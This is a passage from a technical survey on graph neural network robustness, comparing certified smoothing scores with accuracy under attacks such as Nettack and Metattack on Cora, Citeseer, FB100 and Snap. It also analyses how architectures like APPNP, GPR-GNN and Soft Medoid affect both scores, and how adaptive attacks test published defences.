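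For Nettack, Zhu and colleagues drew three sets of 60 target nodes and allowed as many edge changes per target as the target had links. They chose the targets at random because Nettack's original procedure picks only nodes that a GCN classifies correctly, which gives the GCN an unfair advantage. Metattack could change 20% of all edges, or about 1,000 on Cora and 15,700 on FB100. They ran both attacks as poisoning and as evasion. They certified the models on the test nodes of the clean graphs, with a million noisy copies each and three kinds of noise: mixed, addition-only and deletion-only.

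The accuracies below are percentages after poisoning.

| Model | Cora: AC | Cora: Nettack | Cora: Metattack | Citeseer: AC | Citeseer: Nettack | Citeseer: Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 10.11 | 58.3 | 62.6 | 9.87 | 56.1 | 49.7 |
| GPR-GNN | 4.42 | 21.7 | 48.3 | 4.63 | 24.4 | 35.3 |
| FAGCN | 4.30 | 26.1 | 60.1 | 4.07 | 25.6 | 53.2 |
| H2GCN | 3.96 | 38.9 | 57.8 | 2.96 | 27.2 | 54.3 |
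| GraphSAGE | 2.16 | 36.7 | 54.7 | 2.21 | 31.7 | 59.7 |
| CPGNN | 1.87 | 47.2 | 74.6 | 2.03 | 40.6 | 68.1 |
| GAT | 1.61 | 13.9 | 41.7 | 1.29 | 8.9 | 48.4 |
| GCN | 1.40 | 18.3 | 32.0 | 1.79 | 20.6 | 49.4 |

The correlation between AC and accuracy under Nettack poisoning is 0.52 on Cora, 0.52 on Citeseer, 0.67 on FB100 and 0.90 on Snap. The two rankings are positively related on all four graphs, unlike the −0.9 on Cora ML. The models are least useful on Snap, where the correlation is highest. Even without an attack, they classified only 24% to 31% of the targets correctly, with five classes to choose from.

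Much of the agreement comes from the gap between the two baselines, GCN and GAT, and the other six designs. On all four graphs, each of the six beats both baselines on AC and under Nettack poisoning. Among those six, the coefficient falls to −0.09 on Cora and −0.14 on Citeseer, though it is still 0.26 on FB100 and 0.83 on Snap. On the two citation graphs, GCN and GAT rank last and APPNP ranks first on both scores, but the order of the models in between hardly matches.

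Two models cause most of the disagreement there. On both Cora and Citeseer, CPGNN ranks second under Nettack and sixth by AC, while GPR-GNN ranks sixth under Nettack and second by AC. Together they account for 32 of the 40 points in the sum of squared rank differences on each graph.

The coefficients are lower under Metattack: 0.50 on Cora, −0.07 on Citeseer, 0.40 on FB100 and 0.60 on Snap. On Citeseer, GPR-GNN has the second-highest AC but the lowest accuracy after poisoning, at 35.3% compared with 48.4% for the next-lowest model.

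The certificate doesn't cover poisoning, so it didn't fail in this case. When Zhu and colleagues applied the Metattack graph to GPR-GNN after training, its accuracy fell only from 70.7% to 69.8%. Nearly all the damage came from training on the altered graph.

Zhu and colleagues also attacked several defended models but didn't certify them, because recomputing steps such as a low-rank approximation for every noisy copy took too much computation. Their study therefore can't confirm or refute the SVD-GCN result from Cora ML. Combining one paper's certificate with the other's attack wouldn't settle the question, because two implementations of the same defence can behave very differently. Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of SVD-GCN that differ in when the self-loops (each node's link to itself) enter the low-rank approximation. With a rank-5 approximation on Citeseer, one had 60.0% accuracy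 under Nettack poisoning and the other 33.3%.

### How much agreement to expect

Rankings of the same models by two attacks, or by two certificates, don't agree perfectly either, so a coefficient of 0.52 may not be as low as it sounds. The table compares the rankings of Zhu and colleagues' eight models in several ways.

| Graph | AC and Nettack poisoning | AC and Nettack evasion | AC and Metattack poisoning | Nettack and Metattack poisoning | AC with mixed and deletion-only noise |
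|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Citeseer | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.07 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| FB100 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Snap | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Nettack and Metattack agree with each other at only 0.69 on Citeseer. AC agrees with Nettack slightly better than Metattack does on FB100, and much better on Snap. The mismatch between certificates and attacks is clear only on the two citation graphs, where the attacks agree with each other much more than with AC.

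The last column compares two certified scores that come from the same method and differ only in the noise. Their correlation is 0.40 on Cora, lower than the correlation between AC and Nettack, and close to zero on Citeseer. With deletion-only noise, GAT rises from seventh to third on Cora and CPGNN falls from sixth to last. The deletion-only scores are much closer together, between 4.92 and 6.38, so small differences decide the order. On Cora, their correlation with Nettack poisoning is exactly zero.

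Replacing poisoning with evasion makes the comparison fairer, because the certificate also concerns changes made after training. For Nettack, this leaves the order of the models on Cora unchanged and raises the agreement with AC on the other three graphs. The largest rise, from 0.67 to 0.86 on FB100, is mainly due to CPGNN. It classified 49.4% of the targets correctly after poisoning but only 15.6% after evasion, which moves it from first place to fourth, closer to its fifth place by AC.

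Switching Metattack to evasion lowers the correlation with AC to −0.40 on Cora and −0.55 on Citeseer, but the attack hardly works this way. On Cora, every model lost less than two percentage points, so the ranking after the attack is almost the same as the ranking before it. APPNP comes last after the attack, although it lost only 0.07 points, because its clean accuracy of 72.9% is the lowest of the eight.

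Ranking the models by lost accuracy gives a completely different result. The correlation with AC is then 0.95 on Cora and 0.81 on Citeseer. (On FB100 and Snap, accuracy changed by less than half a point in either direction, so a ranking there would be mostly noise.)

The figures are probably high because Metattack optimises its changes for the model that will be trained on them. A thousand such changes may act rather like random errors on a model whose weights are already fixed, and AC measures tolerance of random errors. The models differ by only tenths of a point in places, so the exact values are not very reliable. Still, they suggest that AC and attacked accuracy disagree partly because attacked accuracy depends more on how accurate a model was before the attack. This doesn't explain the disagreement for Nettack on Cora, where ranking by loss and by accuracy gives the same order.

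Many of these correlations could be due to chance. Two unrelated rankings of eight models have a correlation of 0.52 or more about one time in ten, and one above 0.74 or below −0.74 about one time in twenty. If the eight models were a random sample of architectures, which they are not, the 0.52 on Cora would be compatible with a true correlation between about −0.3 and 0.9.

The attacked scores are also uncertain. On Cora, H2GCN beats GraphSAGE under Nettack poisoning by 2.2 percentage points, or four of the 180 targets. On Citeseer, GraphSAGE's score of 31.7% has a standard deviation of 10.9 points over the three sets of targets. The data are therefore enough to rule out a reliable reversal of the rankings on Snap, but not to tell whether the rankings on Cora agree moderately or not at all.

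### Explanations for the mismatch

Zhu and colleagues noticed that the certified and empirical rankings differed in both their own results and those of Geisler and colleagues, and they suggested several reasons. Their tables allow a rough check of some of these reasons.

They first mention the difference in how many edges are changed. The certificates cover at most two edge additions with these settings, while Metattack changes hundreds or thousands of edges and Nettack changes dozens at well-connected nodes. A model that is stable under one or two changes may still fail under fifty. This explanation is possible, but it doesn't account for which graphs show the most disagreement. An average node has about 4 links on Cora and 77 on FB100, so Nettack's budget exceeds the certified radius by far more on FB100, yet AC and Nettack agree better there. This is a weak test, because there are only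 four graphs and they differ in many other ways.

Zhu and colleagues also point out that attacks mostly add edges, and that additions are hard to certify. They say the average certified radius for additions is generally below one, so most nodes have no certificate against even a single added edge. The average is below one for seven of the eight models on Cora, Citeseer and Snap, but above one for seven of the eight on FB100.

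AC's emphasis on deletions doesn't seem to explain why the certified and Nettack rankings differ on the citation graphs, Cora and Citeseer. If it did, a certified score based only on additions should agree better with Nettack on those graphs. With addition-only noise, the correlation with Nettack poisoning is 0.40 on Cora, 0.43 on Citeseer, 0.75 on FB100 and 0.92 on Snap. These correlations are lower than with mixed noise on Cora and Citeseer, where the disagreement was greatest, and slightly higher on FB100 and Snap. The addition-only score is a crude measure, though, because its maximum radius is one.

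Another reason they give is that the certificates apply to the smoothed models and the attacks to the base models. Neither study attacked a smoothed model, so the published results can't show how much this matters. Testing both versions of each model on the same altered graphs would separate this effect from the looseness of the certificates. This would take a lot of computation, because each smoothed prediction needs many runs of the base model, but it would be feasible for a few hundred target nodes.

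Their last reason is that a missing certificate doesn't imply that an attack exists. This matters most for models at the bottom of the certified ranking. For example, CPGNN's average certified radius for additions on Cora is 0.14, so it could be much more robust than its AC suggests, and its results under attack seem to indicate that it is. The certificate establishes far more robustness for APPNP, whose average is 1.86.

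Zhu and colleagues conclude that certified scores complement empirical ones but can't yet replace them, and leave the relation between the two to future work. They don't mention the difference between poisoning and evasion in this discussion, although their main attack results are for poisoning. Judging by their tables, this difference explains a good part of the mismatch on FB100 and the fall of GPR-GNN on Citeseer, but none of the mismatch with Nettack on Cora.

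The attacks and certificates also cover different nodes. The Nettack scores come from 180 targets and the certificates from the test nodes, about 2,000 on Cora. Since Zhu and colleagues drew the targets at random, this difference should add noise more than bias. It could also introduce a bias in Geisler and colleagues' experiment, which followed the original Nettack setup.

### Comparisons in which the scores agree

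Certified and empirical rankings agree much more when the models are versions of the same design. The clearest example is Geisler and colleagues' Soft Medoid GDC. As its temperature falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.2, AC on Cora ML rises from 4.31 to 5.07 and 5.60. Accuracy after PGD rises from 65.6% to 68.0% and 71.9%, and accuracy after Metattack from 43.3% to 45.9% and 47.4%. Nettack's failure rate falls from 54% to 53%, then rises to 62%. On Citeseer, AC and robustness to all three attacks rise at every step. Only DICE breaks the pattern on both graphs. The version with temperature 0.2 does worst under DICE, probably because that version also has the lowest clean accuracy.

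Another case is adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the current model and trains it on the altered graph. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, report that their version substantially improves both empirical and certified robustness, to the level of the best existing defences. They combined it with models that learn how much weight to give neighbours at each distance, including GPR-GNN. On Cora ML, the adversarially trained GPR-GNN was four times as robust as with ordinary training, measured by the drop in accuracy after an attack. Zhu and colleagues had trained the same architecture in the ordinary way and found it one of the weakest under Nettack.

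This is agreement about whether a change improves a model, which is easier to reach than agreement about how to rank many different models. A training method that makes predictions depend less on individual edges should help against both adversarially chosen and random edge changes. Architectures can also differ in clean accuracy, in how they use distant nodes and in how well an attack computed on a GCN transfers to them, and each difference can affect one score more than the other.

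Gosch and colleagues also found a flaw in earlier evaluations of adversarial training that could make the two scores agree for the wrong reason. In the transductive setting, which is usual for Cora, the model is trained on the whole clean graph, including the test nodes but not their labels. They prove that a model can then become perfectly robust to changes made after training, without losing accuracy, by storing the clean graph and using it in place of any graph it receives later. Such a model is robust because it ignores every change to the graph, and it has not learned to resist harmful ones.

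An earlier adversarial training method by Xu and colleagues also used self-training, in which a first model labels the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on those labels. Gosch and colleagues found that most of the reported gain in robustness came from self-training, and that adversarial training without it could make a GCN less robust. When they combined self-training and adversarial training with GPR-GNN and used a very strong attack during training, accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant however many edges the attacker changed. The model had learned to behave like an MLP and memorised which label went with which node's features.

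A smoothing certificate wouldn't expose this problem. If a model replaces every graph with the stored one, it makes the same prediction for all the noisy copies, so the vote is unanimous and every correctly classified node gets the largest possible radius. The model would come first in both rankings and still be useless on a graph that had legitimately changed. To prevent memorising the training graph from helping, Gosch and colleagues use an inductive setting, in which the test nodes are absent during training.

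They also criticise the attack budgets of earlier work, because limiting only the total number of changes lets an attacker rewire a few nodes completely. They calculate that 5% of the edges on Cora ML amounts to 798 changes, while an average node has 5.68 links. Their own attack also limits the changes at each node. These local limits should make attacked scores more comparable with smoothing certificates, which cover only a few changes per prediction.

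The thesis *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* takes a third approach. It defends against attacks on node features with GCORN, a GCN whose weight matrices stay close to orthonormal during training. An orthonormal matrix doesn't stretch its input, so a small change to a node's features can't grow as it passes through the weights. The thesis also derives a link between this property and a model's expected robustness.

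Even if GCORN did well on both scores, that would be little evidence of robustness to edge changes, because robustness to feature changes can rise while robustness to edge changes falls. Geisler and colleagues certified their models for both. On Cora ML, the plain GCN had an AC of 5.73 for feature changes and 1.84 for edge changes, while Soft Medoid GDC with T = 0.2 had 2.90 and 5.60. A variant of Soft Medoid GDC that they adjusted for feature attacks reached 7.15 for features but only 1.12 for edges. The most robust model for one kind of change can therefore be among the least robust for the other, even when both are certified with the same method.

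## How architecture affects the two scores

Attacks test how far one chosen edge can move a GNN's prediction, while smoothing certificates test how much the prediction varies when edges are randomly added or removed. Both depend on the GNN's design. Some designs improve both scores, and others mainly improve one. Few experiments have changed one part of a design at a time, so several explanations for particular models' scores are still conjecture.

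### One false edge under three averaging rules

Suppose a model gives each paper a score that is positive for the correct class and negative for a wrong one. One paper scores 1.0, and its three neighbours score 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. An attacker then links it to a paper that scores −5.

A plain average over the paper and its neighbours falls from 1.0 to −0.2, so the prediction changes. An APPNP-style model with a restart weight of 0.9 takes 90% of its result from the paper's own score and 10% from that average, which gives 0.88.

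Soft Medoid, the robust average that Geisler and colleagues introduced, gives each input a weight that depends on its total distance from all the others:

$$s_i = \frac{\exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_i\rVert\big)}{\sum_q \exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_q\rVert\big)}, \qquad t = \sum_i s_i x_i$$

Here the x are the inputs and T is the temperature. The false neighbour's distances to the other inputs add up to 24, while those of the paper itself add up to 6.4. With T = 1, the false neighbour's weight is therefore below one hundred-millionth, and the result is 0.98. Adding more false neighbours with the same score gives:

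| False edges | Plain average | Soft Medoid, T = 1 | Restart weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 3 | −1.57 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 4 | −2.00 | −2.69 | 0.70 |

Three false edges barely affect Soft Medoid, but with four, half of its inputs are false and it does worse than the plain average. The restart model loses a little with each false edge but never falls below 0.4, however many the attacker adds.

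However, the restart model depends on the paper's own features. If the paper's own score were −1, the plain average over the clean neighbourhood would still be 0.5, and its prediction would be correct. The restart model would give −0.85, so its prediction would be wrong, though very stable.

### Separate treatment of a node's own features

A GCN combines a node's own vector with its neighbours' vectors and treats them all the same way. The six other designs in Zhu et al.'s comparison treat the node's own vector separately. GraphSAGE and H2GCN concatenate the vectors before later steps combine them, while APPNP, GPR-GNN, FAGCN and CPGNN add the node's own information back with a separate weight.

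Zhu and colleagues explain in their Theorem 3 why this should help. They compare two linear layers:

$$f_s(A,X) = \bar{A}_s X W, \qquad f(A,X;\alpha) = \big((1-\alpha)\bar{A} + \alpha I\big) X W$$

X holds the node features, and W holds the learned weights. Multiplying by Ā averages over a node's neighbours, and multiplying by Ā_s averages over the neighbours and the node itself. The second layer gives the node's own features the weight α and its neighbours the remaining 1 − α. For a node with d neighbours, the two layers are identical when α = 1/(1 + d).

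The theorem concerns a single edge change that increases the attacker's loss. If homophily h exceeds 1/C, where C is the number of classes, and α exceeds 1/(1 + d), then the loss increases strictly less with the second layer. (The published statement uses the degree of the node at the other end of the altered edge and the proof uses both degrees, so the result is clearest when they are equal.)

The proof also yields the size of the increase. For a new edge to a node of another class, it simplifies to

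$$\Delta L = \frac{(1-\alpha)(C-1)}{d\,(Cs-1)}, \qquad s = \alpha + (1-\alpha)h$$

A larger α helps by giving the false edge less weight and the correct class a larger share s of the clean input. With seven classes, a homophily of 0.8 and three neighbours, the increase from one false edge is 0.30 for the ordinary layer and 0.034 for the layer with α = 0.9. The prediction changes when the total increase exceeds 1. If the effects of several edges added up, changing the prediction would take four false edges for the ordinary layer and 30 for the layer with α = 0.9.

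These figures depend on the strong assumptions that every node's features point to its correct class with equal strength and that every node's neighbours have the same mix of classes. They also require that the attack happens after training and that the new edge doesn't reduce the weights of the existing ones. The proof covers only one layer and edges connected directly to the target.

The assumption about features matters most, because if it held, a model that used only the features would always be right. On Cora, the MLP baseline, which uses only the features, is right about 65% of the time. The advantage of a larger α can also reverse on heterophilous graphs. With five classes and a homophily of 0.134, as on Snap, by the same proof a smaller α has the advantage for nodes with more than about 12 links.

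Comparing GCN with GraphSAGE comes closest to a controlled test, since Zhu and colleagues describe GraphSAGE as similar to a GCN with separate treatment added. GraphSAGE had a higher AC and higher accuracy under Nettack poisoning on all four graphs. On FB100, for example, its AC was 6.98, compared with 5.19 for GCN, and its accuracy under attack was 33.9%, compared with 0%. The two models also weight neighbours differently, so separate treatment may not be the only cause.

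Theorem 3 doesn't cover random noise, but part of its reasoning should still apply. Most random links on Cora join papers of different classes, and a model that gives neighbours less weight is also less affected by these links. This would explain why all six designs beat GCN and GAT on both scores, though not why the six rank so differently among themselves.

### APPNP and GPR-GNN

APPNP spreads its feature-based predictions R along the edges with a scheme known as personalised PageRank:

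$$R^{(k)} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{A}\,R^{(k-1)} + \alpha R^{(0)}$$

Here Ã is the adjacency matrix with the GCN's edge weights, and α is the restart weight. Zhu and colleagues tried α values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and used 0.9 on every graph. The node's own prediction then has a weight of 0.9, while predictions one step away have a weight of about 0.09 and those two steps away about 0.009.

This APPNP model is therefore close to an MLP, and its results are consistent with that. Its clean accuracy on Cora, 72.9%, is roughly midway between the MLP's and the GCN's. When Nettack changed the graph after training, APPNP's accuracy on the targets fell only from 72.2% to 67.8%, while the GCN's fell from 82.8% to 23.9%. Because APPNP gives neighbours a weight of about a tenth, random links also have little effect on it, so its votes are nearly unanimous.

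Zhu and colleagues published no certificates for lower restart weights, so they didn't test this explanation directly. Geisler and colleagues certified an APPNP with its designers' default settings on Cora ML. Its clean accuracy was 83.6%, so it presumably relied much more on neighbours than Zhu et al.'s APPNP did. Its AC was 1.8 times the GCN's, compared with 7.2 times in Zhu et al.'s study on Cora. The graphs and sample sizes differ, but the comparison suggests that much of APPNP's lead comes from the high restart weight.

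A restart weight of α = 0.9 doesn't strictly limit the neighbours' influence to 10%, because the GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few links. Suppose a node with 77 links gains 77 false ones to nodes that previously had one link each. The false neighbours' total weight would be 0.5 in a plain average, but it is 3.6 in the GCN, or 0.36 after multiplying by 1 − α.

Zhu and colleagues found that Nettack's single-edge attacks on FB100 and Snap almost always used nodes with only one or two links. This may be why APPNP lost 9.5 points on FB100 but only 4.4 on Cora under evasion attacks, but nobody has tested this explanation by changing the edge weights.

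GPR-GNN also spreads predictions along the edges, but it learns a weight γ for each distance:

$$Z = \sum_{k} \gamma_k \tilde{A}^k R^{(0)}$$

Zhu and colleagues also set alpha to 0.9 for GPR-GNN, but in this model alpha only determines the starting values of the weights γ. The clean accuracy of 81.8% on Cora suggests that training moved much of the weight to the neighbours.

On the citation graphs, GPR-GNN ranks second of the eight models by AC but sixth under Nettack poisoning. The ranks can differ this much because a model with the second-highest AC can still have a weak certificate against added edges. On Cora, GPR-GNN's average certified radius for additions is 0.63, so at least 37% of the correctly classified nodes have no certificate against even one added edge. Nettack adds about as many edges as the target already has.

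This doesn't explain why models with a lower AC resist Nettack better. Zhu and colleagues give general reasons for the mismatch but none specific to GPR-GNN. Their results rule out poisoning as the main cause. When Nettack changed the graph only after training, GPR-GNN's accuracy on the Cora targets was 29.4%, up from 21.7% under poisoning, but still the lowest of the six designs that treat a node's own features separately.

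Two other explanations are possible, though both are conjecture. First, GPR-GNN averages over many nodes at several distances, which may largely cancel the effect of random links but not the effect of links chosen to connect a node to a single wrong class.

The other possibility is that Nettack is unusually effective against GPR-GNN. Nettack chooses edges using a linear two-layer GCN, and GPR-GNN also spreads its predictions linearly with the same edge weights. GraphSAGE, H2GCN and CPGNN combine neighbours differently, so the edges Nettack chooses may harm them less.

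*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studies graph patterns, architecture and model size on four datasets with three attacks, and derives eleven design guidelines. It introduces two measures, including the adversarial transferability rate, which uses accuracy to measure how well an attack made for one GNN works on another. Both measures are empirical, so they are relevant to the ranking under attack but not to the certified one.

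A direct test would fix GPR-GNN's distance weights at several values, then certify each version and attack it with edges chosen for that version. If averaging were the cause, giving distant nodes more weight should raise AC without a similar gain under attack. If the choice of substitute were the cause, GPR-GNN's disadvantage should shrink when every model is attacked with edges chosen for it.

CPGNN shows the opposite pattern, with a low AC and good results under Nettack. It multiplies the class beliefs of a node's neighbours by a learned matrix that describes which classes tend to connect, then adds up the results instead of averaging them. Each random link therefore adds a full extra term to the sum, which may make the votes less consistent. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation either.

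### Filtering the graph

SVD-GCN uses a low-rank approximation of the adjacency matrix. It breaks the matrix down into patterns of connection and keeps only the k strongest, which mostly reflect large groups of nodes. A single false edge between two groups hardly affects these patterns. As Wu and colleagues note, the SVD-GCN paper found that Nettack affects only the high-rank part of the graph, which the approximation discards.

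Smoothing noise, by contrast, affects the whole graph at once. With deletion-only noise on Cora ML, Geisler and colleagues measured an AC of 2.39 for SVD-GCN and 4.42 for the plain GCN. Random deletions alone thus make SVD-GCN's votes much less consistent than the plain GCN's, even though most models tolerate deletions well. This may be because the strongest patterns change from one noisy copy to the next. Comparing the approximations of many noisy copies would test this, but the published results don't include that.

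One of Zhu et al.'s two versions of SVD-GCN adds self-loops after the approximation, which leaves them at full strength, and the other adds them before. With rank 5 on Citeseer, the average self-loop was 22.3 times as strong as the average entry between two different nodes in the first version, and 9.0 times as strong in the second. The first version therefore gives a node's own features extra weight, much like the second layer in Theorem 3. The table gives accuracy on the Nettack targets in percent.

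| Rank | Self-loops after: clean | Self-loops after: poisoned | Self-loops before: clean | Self-loops before: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.9 | 60.0 | 35.0 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 65.0 | 57.8 | 45.0 | 31.7 |
| 15 | 63.9 | 52.8 | 46.7 | 33.9 |
| 50 | 66.7 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 28.9 |

Zhu and colleagues take these results as support for separate treatment, but at rank 5 the gap between the versions was already 29 points before the attack and shrank to 27 afterwards. The first version lost 3.9 points to poisoning and the second lost 1.7, so the order of the steps mainly affected how well the model worked even without an attack. The evidence is better at rank 50, where the first version lost 18.4 points and the second lost 30.5. On FB100, the result at rank 50 was reversed, with losses of 48.9 and 31.7 points.

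They didn't certify either version. Geisler and colleagues used rank 50 and apparently the implementation that adds self-loops afterwards, so the near-reversal of the rankings on Cora ML may apply only to that version.

Jaccard-GCN scores each edge between two papers by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across both, and removes the edge if the score is below a threshold. Geisler and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01. Two papers with 50 distinct words each that share only one word score 1/99, which is just enough to keep the edge. An attacker can therefore get past the filter by linking the target to papers from another class that share a word or two with it.

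On Cora ML with addition-only noise, AC was 0.01 for Jaccard-GCN and 0.21 for the plain GCN. This is unexpected, because such a filter should remove at least some random links and so raise the certified score. With deletion-only noise the two were almost equal, at 4.39 and 4.42, so the weakness lies in added edges. One possible reason is that the filter cleaned the training graph but not every noisy copy, so the model's input contained far more false links in the vote than in training. Geisler and colleagues don't describe this filtering step.

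The attacked and certified versions of Jaccard-GCN may also have had different inputs. Geisler and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 77.7% beside the certificates, for features that only record whether a word occurs. In the attack experiment, accuracy was 80.1% after DICE had altered 10% of the edges. An attack is unlikely to make the same model more accurate, so the attack experiment probably used different word features.

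Cleaning can also be part of the voting procedure. *AuditVotes* (Lai et al., 2025) cleans each noisy graph before the GNN classifies it. The smoothing guarantee still holds because it applies to any base model, and the cleaner and GNN together count as a single base model. If the cleaner removes most of the random links, the GNN receives a graph much closer to the one it was trained on, so its votes should agree more often.

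The certificate covers the cleaner, the GNN and the vote together, so an attack on the GNN alone would test a different system. A cleaner that removes random links well may also miss an attacker's links, which can be chosen to resemble real ones.

### Robust averaging

Soft Medoid changes how a node combines its neighbours and leaves the graph as it is. As the temperature approaches zero, it selects the input closest to all the others (the medoid), and as the temperature grows, it approaches the plain average. The breakdown point is the smallest share of inputs that an attacker must control to move the result arbitrarily far. Geisler and colleagues prove that Soft Medoid's breakdown point approaches 0.5 at any finite temperature, whereas an attacker needs to control only one input to move a plain average arbitrarily far.

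When edges have different weights, the guarantee holds only if the false edges have less than half of the total weight. Even then, it only limits how far the result can move. A change within that limit can still alter the predicted class, so the breakdown point isn't a certificate for the prediction.

The same mechanism should help against both chosen and random links. In an average noisy copy of Cora ML, a paper keeps about 3.4 real links and gains 2.8 random ones. Counting the paper itself, about 39% of its inputs are random, which is below the breakdown point. The certificates fit this explanation, since the relative improvement is much larger for added edges. Replacing the plain GCN with Soft Medoid GDC (T = 0.2) tripled AC from 0.21 to 0.66 with addition-only noise, but raised it only from 4.42 to 4.91 with deletion-only noise.

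Nodes with few links are a problem because two or three false edges may make up half of their inputs. Geisler and colleagues therefore combined Soft Medoid with GDC, which gives each node more neighbours. On Cora ML, GDC alone raised the GCN's AC only from 1.84 to 1.98, while the combination reached 5.60.

Soft Medoid without GDC scored 1.86, but this was at T = 50, where it is close to a plain average, so the score doesn't show how much a low temperature would achieve by itself. With GDC, averaging softly over several central neighbours worked better than always choosing the exact medoid, which scored 4.05, or taking the median of each coordinate, which scored 2.38.

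Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, introduced a cheaper version called Soft Median. Soft Medoid compares every pair of neighbours, while Soft Median measures each neighbour's distance from one central point x̄, the median of each coordinate:

$$s_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert \bar{x} - x_i\rVert}{T\sqrt{d}}\Big)$$

Here d is the number of coordinates. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of neighbours instead of its square, and the breakdown point is still 0.5. In the example with one false edge, Soft Median gives 1.00 at T = 1.

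Their experiments separate the effect of robust averaging from that of the wider neighbourhood. They used PR-BCD on a substitute GCN to choose which 10% of the edges in Cora ML to change. This attack searches one random subset of the possible edge changes at a time. Accuracy after the attack was 64.5% for the GCN, 67.4% with GDC, and 75.2% with GDC and Soft Median. PPRGo, which takes a single average weighted by personalised PageRank, reached 70.0%, or 77.0% with Soft Median. Clean accuracy can't explain these differences, because it was between 82.1% and 84.2% for all five models.

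They also measured how far the attack shifted the vectors inside the network. The shift was 20% smaller with Soft Median than with the GCN's weighted sum, and smaller still with Soft Medoid. But Soft Medoid wasn't consistently more accurate under attack, so a smaller shift doesn't always mean more correct predictions. In a separate experiment, they found that Soft Median can improve certified robustness too.

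### Robustness to edges and to features

Soft Medoid's gain in robustness to edge changes comes partly at the expense of robustness to feature changes. The certificates in Geisler et al.'s 2020 study show how this trade-off depends on the temperature:

| Model | Cora ML: edges | Cora ML: features | Citeseer: edges | Citeseer: features | Pubmed: edges | Pubmed: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
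| GCN | 1.84 | 5.73 | 1.24 | 4.43 | 3.23 | 4.40 |
| GDC | 1.98 | 5.80 | 1.13 | 5.21 | 3.10 | 4.32 |
| Soft Medoid GDC, T = 1 | 4.31 | 5.07 | 2.67 | 4.93 | 5.13 | 3.30 |
| Soft Medoid GDC, T = 0.5 | 5.07 | 4.15 | 3.62 | 4.55 | 5.43 | 3.10 |
| Soft Medoid GDC, T = 0.2 | 5.60 | 2.90 | 4.69 | 3.52 | 6.07 | 2.44 |

Each time the temperature falls, AC for edges rises and AC for features falls on all three graphs. Only the temperature changes between these rows, so this is a fairly direct test of its effect. On Citeseer, however, Soft Medoid is worse than the plain GCN for features only at T = 0.2. At the higher temperatures it beats the GCN for both edge and feature changes, though not GDC.

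A plausible reason for the trade-off is that at a low temperature the result depends on a few central neighbours, so changing their words affects it more than it would affect an average over many nodes. Geisler and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

They describe the trade-off as very consistent across approaches and give GAT and APPNP as an example. On Cora ML, GAT scores higher than APPNP for features (5.83 to 5.57) and lower for edges (1.26 to 3.37). On Citeseer, though, APPNP scores higher than GAT for both features (5.08 to 3.60) and edges (2.21 to 0.66), and higher than the GCN for both. The trade-off clearly applies to Soft Medoid's temperature, but not to every pair of architectures.

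The trade-off of a high restart weight may be greater vulnerability to changes in node features. APPNP with a restart weight of 0.9 takes most of its prediction from the node's own words, so an attacker who can change those words may not need false edges. Zhu and colleagues kept the features fixed in their attacks and certificates, so neither of their scores would measure this weakness.

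## Experiments with adaptive and stronger attacks

Many of the accuracy scores under attack in the previous sections come from transfer attacks, which choose edge changes that harm a substitute GCN. Attacking a defence directly usually lowers its accuracy further, and the size of this extra drop varies greatly between models. Switching to direct attacks can therefore change the empirical ranking of the same models.

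### How a transfer attack can flatter a defence

If a defence removes the edges that would harm the substitute most, the attacker has wasted the budget, and the defence scores well even if other edges would have broken it. Mujkanovic and colleagues observe that this is likely because researchers often design a defence by finding a property that separates one attack's edges from real ones, such as low word similarity, and filtering on it. An attacker who knows about the filter can choose edges that pass it. *GPromptShield* (2026), which concerns attacks on GNNs adapted to new tasks by prompt tuning, gives the same diagnosis and recommends that defences stop relying on hand-picked properties.

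An adaptive attack accounts for the defence's extra steps. It usually computes gradients through the whole defence to estimate how much each possible edge change would hurt the defended model. Some steps make these gradients useless. For example, a filter that removes all edges below a similarity threshold gives those edges a gradient of zero. Mujkanovic and colleagues replace or leave out such steps while they search for harmful edges. They then measure accuracy on the complete defence, so the result is a valid upper bound on worst-case accuracy even if the replacement is crude.

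For poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues introduced Meta-PGD. Like Metattack, it computes gradients through training, but it adjusts many edges at once and can revise early choices. For attacks on single nodes, they added a gradient-free search that repeatedly tries every edge change involving the target or one of its neighbours and makes the most harmful one.

An attack's strength also depends on its objective. Geisler and colleagues (2021) found that global attacks using cross-entropy, the usual training loss, use much of their budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies. When the loss counted only correctly classified nodes, a greedy attack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Pubmed by twice as much.

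### Seven defences attacked directly

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by approach and selected seven, mostly the best-known of their kind, before running any experiments. Four were Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, RGCN and Soft Median GDC. The other three work as follows:

- ProGNN learns a cleaned-up adjacency matrix while it trains the GNN.
- GNNGuard compares the vectors of connected nodes in every layer and gives less weight to edges between dissimilar ones.
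- GRAND trains on many randomly altered versions of the node features and penalises predictions that differ between them.

They left out adversarial training, partly because an adaptive poisoning attack on it would take too much computation.

The experiments attacked each defence on Cora ML and Citeseer, both before and after training. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Local attacks could make up to twice as many changes as the target node had neighbours, with 120 targets per data split. For each budget, the experiments kept the strongest of all the attacks tried, which included reusing graphs altered to harm other defences. Most of the defences and the plain GCN were also tuned to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy.

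The comparison attacks were non-adaptive and computed on an ordinary GCN. The local attack was Nettack, and the global attack was whichever one harmed that GCN most.

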